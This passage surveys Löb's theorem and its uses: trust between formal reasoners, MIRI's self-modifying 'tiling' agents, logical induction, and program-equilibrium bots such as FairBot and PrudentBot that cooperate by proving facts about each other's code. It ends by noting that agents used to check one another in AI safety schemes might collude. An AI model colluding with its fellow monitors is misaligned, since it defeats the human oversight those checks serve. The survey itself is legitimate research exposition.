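Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which rules out a reflection axiom for KT itself, is a special case of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem is about formal systems that prove things about their own proofs. It applies to reasoners if we treat a reasoner's beliefs as the sentences that some formal system proves. Ann's beliefs about Bob are then theorems about what Bob's system proves.

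### The derivability conditions and Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a consistent formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let □*p* mean that *T* proves *p*. The provability operator □ obeys three rules, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

1. If *T* proves *p*, then *T* proves □*p*.
2. *T* proves □(*p* → *q*) → (□*p* → □*q*).
3. *T* proves □*p* → □□*p*.

Condition 1 holds because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and *T* can prove the result of any such calculation. Condition 2 holds because a proof of *p* → *q* and a proof of *p* can be combined into a proof of *q*. Condition 3 is condition 1 stated as a theorem of *T*.

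A reasoner who believes what *T* proves therefore knows a good deal about her own mind. But the conditions do not include the reflection principle, □*p* → *p*. Anyone who trusts *T* will think this principle true, yet *T* can prove it only where it is useless. Löb's theorem is that

if *T* proves □*p* → *p*, then *T* proves *p*.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that means "if *T* proves this sentence, then *p*". Assume that *T* proves □*p* → *p*. Then *T* also proves each of these lines:

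1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → *p*), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → *p*)), by condition 1, from one half of line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → *p*), by condition 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □*p*), by condition 2 again.
5. □ψ → □*p*, because condition 3 supplies □□ψ whenever □ψ holds.
6. □ψ → *p*, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. ψ, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □ψ, by condition 1, from line 7.
9. *p*, from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's theorem is the case where *p* is "0 = 1". Then □*p* → *p* amounts to "*T* does not prove that 0 = 1", meaning that *T* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only if it proves that 0 = 1.

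The theorem also settles a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952, whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when Ann believes it. In Bolander's graphs, the sentence could consistently be either true or false, but if "believes" means "proves", it has to be true. It is then a sentence *H* for which *T* proves *H* ↔ □*H*, so *T* proves □*H* → *H* and therefore, by Löb's theorem, *H*. Barasz and colleagues use the same step to make programs cooperate.

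Thomason showed that a reasoner who trusts all her beliefs at once becomes inconsistent. Löb's theorem shows what follows from trusting a single one. If Ann believes that her proving *p* implies *p*, she already believes *p*.

### What Ann can accept from Bob

Suppose Ann and Bob both believe exactly what *T* proves. Bob reports that he has proved *p* but doesn't show Ann the proof. She has read his source code and knows that he never makes a mistake in his proofs, so she believes □*p*. To infer *p*, she also needs □*p* → *p*, but by Löb's theorem she can prove this only if she can prove *p* without Bob.

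This loss matters most when Ann has to trust Bob in advance. If he already has a proof of *p*, then *T* proves *p*, and Ann can find the proof herself if she searches for long enough. But suppose she must decide today whether to put Bob in charge of a crane, knowing that he will lift a load only after proving that the lift is safe. To prove that every lift he makes will be safe, she needs the general principle that a lift is safe if *T* proves it safe. *T* proves this principle only if it proves that every possible lift is safe, including the ones Bob would refuse to make.

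Ann could adopt the principle as an axiom. Her system would then be *T* plus □*p* → *p* for every sentence *p*, where □ still refers to Bob's system *T*. She would trust Bob, but they would no longer have the same axioms. Hers would be stronger, since they imply that his system is consistent, which he cannot prove.

Ann and Bob cannot consistently trust each other either. Suppose that for every *p*, each has the axiom "if the other proves *p*, then *p*." The fixed-point lemma makes this circular definition possible, but it makes both systems inconsistent. Bob's axioms imply that Ann's system is consistent. Ann can check this, so she can prove that Bob has proved her system consistent. Because she trusts him, she can then prove that her system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to Bob.

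### Three reasoners

Trust can run in one direction through a group of reasoners. For example, one reasoner, Carol, believes what Peano arithmetic proves. Bob has Carol's axioms and also accepts whatever Carol proves. Ann has Bob's axioms and also accepts whatever Bob proves. The formula □<sub>c</sub>φ means that Carol proves φ, and □<sub>b</sub>φ means that Bob proves φ.

Suppose Carol proves *p*, that a certain program never crashes. Ann hears about this only indirectly, by learning that Bob has proved that Carol has a proof. She can reason as follows:

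1. □<sub>b</sub>□<sub>c</sub>*p*. This is what Ann has learned.
2. □<sub>b</sub>(□<sub>c</sub>*p* → *p*). Ann can see that this is one of Bob's axioms.
3. □<sub>b</sub>*p*, by condition 2 for Bob's system.
4. *p*, by Ann's axiom about Bob.

A weaker reasoner cannot trust a stronger one in this way. Ann can prove that Bob's system is consistent, but Bob can't accept this even if he learns that she has proved it. Carol cannot accept in general what either of them proves. She can trust only weaker reasoners, such as one who uses just a finite number of the axioms of arithmetic. Trusting Ann requires a fourth, still stronger system. If all three had Ann's axioms, each could prove more than Carol can now, but none could trust the others.

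### An agent and its successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, both working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, and named it the Löbian obstacle. Their agent can rewrite its own code, so the reasoner it has to trust is a later version of itself.

An agent that improves itself can't check a successor by working out everything the successor will do, because an agent that could do so would already be as clever as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, or they would have played world-class chess themselves, but they knew from its design that it was trying to win. Fallenstein and Soares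 argue that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't satisfy the principle, and they review agents that use formal proofs instead. They don't expect real agents to rely entirely on proofs, but they regard proof as the best formal model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent with a default action for every situation. A clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, may propose a different action, but it must supply a proof in *T* that the proposal has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes that *T* proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as it would by following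 its defaults.

One possible action is to become a new agent of the same design, with new defaults that are at least as good as the old ones. To justify it, the suggester must prove that the new agent will do at least as well as the new defaults. The new agent will take either its default action or one it has proved to be at least as good, so the proof works if *T* proves that whatever the new agent proves is true. If the new agent also uses *T*, Löb's theorem applies, and *T* would have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new default, which would make the new defaults the worst possible. With ordinary set theory as *T*, the agent cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites of itself.

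Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show that too much trust is also dangerous. An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Because it trusts such a proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because it can't trust its own future proof, so it has to press the button now. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

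The simplest solution is for each agent to trust a successor with weaker axioms, as in the chain of Ann, Bob and Carol. An agent with seven layers of trust above ordinary set theory can build a successor with six, which can build one with five. The seventh successor has no layers left and cannot justify building another.

A better approach is an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves only truths and trusts the next. Fallenstein and Soares use such a sequence to justify an unlimited number of rewrites, but each theory trusts the next only about statements that say every number *n* has some property a computer can check for each *n*. "At every time *n*, the agent has not yet destroyed the world" has this form if the world is computable, but "Somebody will eventually press the button" does not.

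*Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls designs with an infinite chain of trust "waterfalls". The consistency waterfall modifies an early version, Marcello's waterfall, so that it no longer procrastinates. Another design, model polymorphism, uses the fact that an agent and its successor act at different times. The agent can keep its formal system and trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions, though only for some of its goals.

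| Design | Can approve a successor | Avoids endless delay | Can leave its code unchanged | Can copy a twin's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven layers of trust** | Seven times | Yes | No | No |
| **Marcello's waterfall** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Consistency waterfall** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Model polymorphism** | For some goals | Yes | Yes | No |

The fourth column matters because an agent that is required to prove its future self safe, but can't, will want to destroy or replace itself. The waterfall designs avoid this by using slightly modified successors, but agents built this way have to keep rewriting themselves.

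The last column concerns a twin who has already made the decision that the agent now faces. Copying the twin would save work, and the agent can prove that the twin takes only actions the twin has proved safe. But the twin has the same axioms, so the agent can't conclude that the twin's action is safe. A reader of the list objected that perhaps the agent shouldn't be able to conclude this. If it could, then somebody could tell the agent that it was about to take some harmful action, and the agent would conclude that the action was safe and take it. The author then added the condition that the twin must have made the decision without copying anyone.

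An agent may not even be able to trust its own notes. If it proves *p* and writes this down, a week later it can conclude from the note only that it once proved *p*. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that the agent act on □*p*, □□*p* and so on as if they were *p*, without believing *p*. This lets the agent use its notes, but it doesn't help with the twin, because the agent can prove that the twin's conclusion has some number of boxes in front of it, but not how many.

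The obstacle concerns proofs the reasoner hasn't seen, so another option is to demand to see them. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with every modification. A reasoner who checks each proof needn't trust its author. The obstacle would return if a modification replaced the proof checker.

### Being almost right about one's own probabilities

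Löb's theorem depends on proof being all or nothing. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked what happens if a reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences instead of proving them. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) gives their main conclusion that a language can contain its own probability function, even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

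Let *P* assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about *P*. Suppose *P* is coherent, which means that it gives theorems probability 1 and obeys the usual laws of probability. *P* still can't give probability 1 to every true statement about its own probabilities. Let *W* be the sentence "*P* gives *W* a probability below 0.3". If *P*(*W*) is below 0.3 and *P* gives that fact probability 1, then *P*(*W*) must be 1, which is a contradiction. If *P*(*W*) is 0.3 or more and *P* gives that fact probability 1, then *P*(*W*) must be 0, which is also a contradiction. *W* has the same structure as Contrarian, with the jump at 0.3.

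Christiano and his co-authors ask for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*(*a* < *P*(⌜φ⌝) < *b*) = 1.

A reasoner of this kind knows her own probabilities to any degree of accuracy, but not exactly. She can now give *W* a probability of exactly 0.3. She is certain that this probability lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and between any closer limits on either side of 0.3. But she is unsure whether it is below 0.3, and gives that a probability of 0.3. Her beliefs are consistent because *W* means that her probability for *W* is below 0.3.

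The proof that such a *P* exists maps each coherent *P* to the set of coherent probability functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then shows that some *P* belongs to its own set. The theorem extends the argument about unbroken curves to operations whose output is a set, provided that each set contains the averages of its members and that the sets never exclude a limit they approach. The second condition holds because the inequalities are strict.

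One drawback of the result is that the proof gives no way to compute *P*. Another is that *P* cannot favor the standard model of arithmetic. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent *P* which satisfies the scheme gives all its probability to non-standard models, which contain numbers larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. *W* shows why non-standard numbers must appear, since the reasoner gives probability 0.3 to *P*(*W*) being below 0.3 by less than every positive ordinary fraction.

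According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a reasoner who satisfies the scheme can be certain that she is coherent, but she must give probability zero to the claim that she is coherent and satisfies a version of the scheme stated in her own language. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent with such beliefs procrastinates in almost the same way as one that relies on proofs.

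### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes computable reasoners that haven't had time to work out everything that follows from what they know. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea through a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy or sell shares, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. Every day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow and reliable process keeps proving theorems. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, reasonably fast) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

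For example, suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for digits too remote to calculate yet. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells a share in each such sentence receives 50 cents per share and later pays out 10 cents on average. To avoid losing money without limit, the reasoner has to lower its prices to about 10 cents, unless an efficient program can find a better pattern.

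An algorithm can set such prices as follows:

1. List all the efficient traders, and add one more of them to the market each day.
2. Give each trader a budget, and stop any trade that could exceed it.
3. Combine them into one large trader, with budgets small enough that their total is finite.
4. Find prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing today, whatever turns out to be true.

Step 4 is possible because the rules require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. The price of a share goes up if the large trader would buy it and down if the trader would sell it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which this adjustment stops. The continuity rule excludes any trader whose orders jump, since such a trader could behave like Contrarian.

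Logical inductors come to know their own current beliefs. Suppose today's price of φ is 0.6, but the share "today's price of φ is between 0.5 and 0.7" costs only 50 cents. A trader can see today's prices, so it can buy that share and wait for the sentence to be proved by calculation. If this kept happening, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the price of such shares must approach $1 over time. The price of the self-referential sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.3" approaches 0.3, because at 0.2 the sentence would be true and too cheap, and at 0.4 it would be false and too expensive.

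A logical inductor can also be quite confident in its axioms. It becomes ever more certain that no proof from them of up to a million symbols, or any other length it can calculate, reaches a contradiction. But the probability it assigns to "these axioms are consistent" never approaches 1, because the axioms cannot prove that sentence.

Trusting one's future beliefs is closer to what Löb's theorem rules out. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, given that my later probability for φ will be *a*, my present probability for φ should also be *a*. The exact version fails for *W* if the two times are the same and the reasoner gives positive probability to a particular value of *P*(*W*). For instance, given that *P*(*W*) is exactly 0.3, *W* is certainly false. Logical inductors satisfy an approximate version. Given that its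 later price for φ will exceed 0.8, a logical inductor's present price for φ is at least about 0.8. It can therefore trust a conclusion without knowing the argument for it, which a reasoner limited to proofs cannot do.

### What one inductor learns about another

Suppose Ann and Bob are logical inductors with the same axioms but different lists of traders. To Ann, Bob's prices are outputs of a long calculation, like the remote digits of π. She will eventually know each price, since the calculation's result is provable, and she will learn any pattern in the prices that an efficient trader can spot. But her traders see her prices for today and not his, so she isn't guaranteed to know what Bob thinks now.

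Bob's old prices are more useful to Ann, once her traders have had time to calculate them. A trader can buy whenever Bob's old price is higher than Ann's current one and sell whenever it is lower. If Bob were reliably the better judge, this trader would make unlimited profits, so Ann's prices must do at least as well as his old ones in the long run. Ann and Bob also come to agree about every sentence that the axioms prove or refute, but they may disagree forever about other sentences.

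All these guarantees are about the long run, because the definition forbids only unlimited profits. A trader may make a billion dollars if its winnings stop there, so a logical inductor may hold absurd beliefs on any finite number of days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. This limits what we can learn from the theory about Ann and Bob in a single game of matching pennies. *Logical Induction* compares the framework to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable ideal theory of prediction, not to practical algorithms.

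### Agents that test promises

Logical inductors have beliefs but do not choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choice. They point out that the usual assumption of logical omniscience leads to contradictions when an agent's environment contains descriptions of the agent, as in a game where other players predict it. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each specify actions and predict rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and reliably lead to them.

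Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such agents playing against each other. Folk theorems are best known from repeated games, where they show that a wide range of outcomes can be stable as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, the hypothesis "defect, and you will get at least 1" is always correct, so no such agent can average less than 1. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation both meet this condition.

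Cooperation can last even though the agents must also test the hypothesis "defect, and you will get 3". If Ann and Bob are similar enough to run this test at the same moments, both defect and each gets 1 instead of 3. If they test at different moments, the one who defects does get 3, and cooperation breaks down. Rapoport's argument from similarity thus has some force here, though the definition of rationality does not determine which outcome the players will reach.

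### Tiling without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's question for agents that maximise expected utility. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time. In their terms, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two may be an agent and its later self, or a person and a machine.

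Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. This agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its behaviour, because the plan can already include whatever behaviour the modification would produce. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation has settled everything in advance, so the agent isn't really trusting anybody and the Vingean principle fails.

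An agent that chooses each action separately can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and it can't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to assume that situations like this don't arise.

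The main theorem of Demski and colleagues does this without requiring the agent to know its later actions. The agent knows only that they will follow from its decision rule. But it must also expect "whatever action I find best" to be at least as valuable as the best action would be if it knew which one that was. Demski and colleagues compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem covers only modifications that change the agent's response to a single situation.

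*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about value and shows that if the agent underestimates the value of its later choice, a self-modification can look better than staying unchanged, but by no more than the size of the underestimate. Ruling out self-modification in the long run would require this error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the available modifications together.

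Demski and colleagues explain why logical induction, the natural candidate for an agent that learns in this way, isn't enough yet. Updateless decision theory relies on the agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also needs probabilities for its own possible states of belief. On any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only a finite number of sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be far too long to be among them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for the probabilities of such long sentences, which deal with the problem of size. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this kind would yield a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

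## Programs that act on proofs about each other

Löb's theorem prevents Ann from trusting proofs of Bob's that she hasn't seen, but it also lets two programs cooperate in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

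*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, such that no player would gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players reach such an equilibrium if both submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 2, and a player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1. The program compares texts without running the other program, so the endless simulation doesn't start.

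Tennenholtz extends the idea to other games. Each player submits a program that plays an agreed strategy if all the programs' texts match and punishes any player whose text differs. Such programs can sustain in equilibrium any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 1.

This kind of cooperation is fragile because adding a comment to one program ends it. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each proposed the same program in the 1980s. Howard wrote it in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory, so the two versions would defect against each other.

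### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot has two lines:

1. Search for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with FairBot.
2. Cooperate if there is one, and otherwise defect.

For now, we assume that FairBot's search covers every proof, however long, which no real computer could do. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, this FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

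When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Say Ann and Bob have each written their own version. Let *A* mean that Ann's program cooperates with Bob's, and *B* that Bob's cooperates with Ann's. By the definition of FairBot, Peano arithmetic proves □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*. It therefore also proves each of these lines:

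1. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*), because a proof of both yields a proof of each.
2. (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), from the two definitions.
3. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), from lines 1 and 2.
4. *A* ∧ *B*, by Löb's theorem.

Both searches therefore succeed. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so Ann and Bob can write them in different programming languages. The programs can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided both systems include a common one in which the argument works.

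### Working out a match level by level

Barasz and colleagues give a mechanical method for programs they call modal agents, whose moves depend only on what is provable about how their opponents act towards them and towards certain simpler programs. FairBot is a modal agent, but the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is not, because it can treat two programs differently even when they always behave alike.

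The method assigns each sentence a truth value at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on, using one special rule:

□*p* is true at a level if *p* is true at every lower level.

"And", "or" and "not" work as usual within each level. There is nothing below level 0, so every sentence of the form □*p* is true there. The values eventually stop changing, and the final value gives the program's actual move. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does this calculation efficiently.

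Level 0 represents the possibility that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and so proves everything. Peano arithmetic can't rule this out, because it can't prove its own consistency. The system PA+1 adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which rules out level 0. PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent, which also rules out level 1. A sentence true at every level is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, and one true from level 2 upwards is a theorem of PA+2.

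The simplest opponents are DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates. FairBot gets only 2 against CooperateBot when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if it passes both of these tests:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot.

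The symbol ⊥ stands for a false sentence such as "0 = 1", so "PA+1 proves *q*" is written □(¬□⊥ → *q*). In the table, C means that the program named first cooperates, and D means that it defects.

| Match | It cooperates if | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | □(it cooperates) | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | □⊥ | C | D | D | D | Defect |
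| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | □(¬□⊥ → ⊥) | C | C | D | D | Defect |

In the last match, CooperateBot passes the first test at every level, so the result depends only on the second. "CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is false, so ⊥ replaces *q*. The sentence ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is true at level 0, where □⊥ is true, but false at level 1. The test puts a box in front of this sentence, so the test fails from level 2 onwards.

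### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger system

For two PrudentBots to cooperate, each must prove that the other defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot does defect against DefectBot, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, since an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 rules this out by adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If both tests used Peano arithmetic alone, PrudentBot would defect against itself and against FairBot. With PA+1, the second test succeeds at every level, and two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason as two FairBots.

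To defect against CooperateBot while still provably cooperating with FairBot, a modal agent needs some test of its opponent against a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent's action depends only on how its opponent treats it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Once FairBot's cooperation is provable, such an agent cannot distinguish the two opponents.

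PrudentBot thus exploits bad play, as Binmore requires of a rational player. Barasz and colleagues defend this exploitation with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold could treat the virus as a CooperateBot because it hasn't mutated into something worse, but nobody would reward it by going out and infecting friends.

No program is best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so it defects against programs that protect themselves from DefectBot. A version of FairBot that defects at every level up to some high number also causes trouble. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with this program if the number is high enough. A contributor to Arbital's *Modal combat* thinks the evidence now suggests that there is no deeply useful definition of the best modal agent.

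### Limiting the length of proofs

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so FairBot<sub>*k*</sub> searches only for proofs of up to *k* characters. Two copies of it cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all either guessed that the copies would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Those who guessed defection thought each copy would wait for the other until it ran out of proofs to check.

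Let □<sub>*n*</sub>*p* mean that *p* has a proof of at most *n* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Critch's version of Löb's theorem is that

if *T* proves □<sub>*f*(*k*)</sub>*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, then *T* proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

How fast the theorem requires the limit *f*(*k*) to grow depends on how long a proof *T* needs to show that another proof exists. Critch expects this length to be roughly proportional to the length of the original proof in a well-designed system, in which case *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*.

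The logarithm appears because one argument of fixed length covers every *k*, and applying it to a particular *k* adds only the symbols needed to write out that number, about log *k* of them. A million, for example, has 20 binary digits. When *k* is large enough, the whole proof therefore fits within *k* characters, even though no proof of that length could describe *k* nested simulations.

Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that FairBot<sub>*k*</sub> cooperates with itself. By definition, it cooperates if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, so the theorem applies with *f*(*k*) = *k*. Critch extends the result to programs with different texts and different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and must search through longer proofs when the other program's text is longer.

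The theorem shows that a short enough proof exists, but not that a program will find it quickly. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so checking each one would be impractical for all but the shortest proofs.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to the same kind of cooperation. Payor's lemma is that

if *T* proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then *T* proves *x*.

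*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* gives a proof that needs only the first two derivability conditions:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), by ordinary logic.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), by conditions 1 and 2.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), by condition 1, from line 4.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one doesn't construct a self-referential sentence.

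In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, *x* is the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. The group is "trustworthy" if □*x* → *x*, meaning that it cooperates if it provably cooperates. If the members all cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy, then by Payor's lemma they cooperate. *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains the difference between Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem in terms of trust in *x*, meaning a proof of □*x* → *x*. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that trusts *x* believes *x*. By Payor's lemma, a reasoner believes *x* if it can prove that trusting *x* would make *x* true.

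The lemma suggests a new FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, the other program cooperates". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* finds that showing two such programs cooperate requires examining only two levels, compared with four for the original. But a follow-up in July 2026 noted that the new program is the original FairBot, since the two definitions are equivalent in provability logic. The lemma therefore makes cooperation easier to prove without changing what the programs do.

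Payor's lemma may be more useful for probabilistic reasoners, for whom Löb's theorem fails. The post on self-referential probabilistic logic argues that the lemma still holds for them, though its author later called the framing "somewhat confused".

### Simulating with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to simulation and makes it stop. The program εGroundedFairBot works as follows:

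1. With a small probability ε, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability ε at every level. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy that move, so both players cooperate. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, counting the one that started it. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20, and the chance that more than 100 programs run is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%.

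The drawback is a small risk of exploitation. When ε is 0.05, DefectBot gets 3 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.1. This is well below the 2 that a player gets by cooperating, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) treats a general version of this program as simulating a repeated game. With probability ε, the program plays a strategy's opening move, and otherwise it plays the strategy's reply to the opponent's simulated move. εGroundedFairBot corresponds to tit for tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

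With three players, this method's simulations can multiply without end. Each program has two others to simulate, so it starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05. If all the programs at a given depth used the same random number, they would stop together, but the twentieth level could have about a million programs running.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether programs of different designs cooperate with each other. εGroundedFairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate because it is provable in arithmetic that εGroundedFairBot copies FairBot's action. εGroundedFairBot does not reach mutual cooperation with PrudentBot, because εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot.

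### Choosing what to prove

FairBot's success may seem to depend on an arbitrary choice about what to search for. CupodBot makes the opposite choice and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the argument about two FairBots shows that two CupodBots defect against each other.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used a transposition argument to solve the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Such an argument can use the symmetry between the programs. Suppose FairBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the two programs and the two moves throughout gives an equally long proof that FairBot defects. But FairBot cooperates if it finds the original proof, so neither proof can exist.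 FairBot therefore defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default, so CupodBot gets 0. The choice of which proof to search for matters because only FairBot's version protects the player from this outcome.

Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some outcomes depend on unsolved questions about how long certain proofs must be, and for those outcomes they proved exactly what the outcome depends on.

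### When the code is hidden

Players can rarely read each other's source code. Barasz and colleagues accept that a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial, and they don't apply their theorems directly to people or governments. LaVictoire and colleagues argue that players usually know something about each other, so the limiting case where they know everything is a reasonable place to start.

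Duclaux and colleagues study the cases in between. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. If the distribution always gives the true program probability 1, this is the original game. If the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, it gives no information about the opponent, and the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged under replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

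In the application that interests Duclaux and colleagues, this is a reason to hide the code, because some safety methods rely on AI agents to check or challenge each other, and agents that cooperate may collude instead.

### Cooperation as one equilibrium among many

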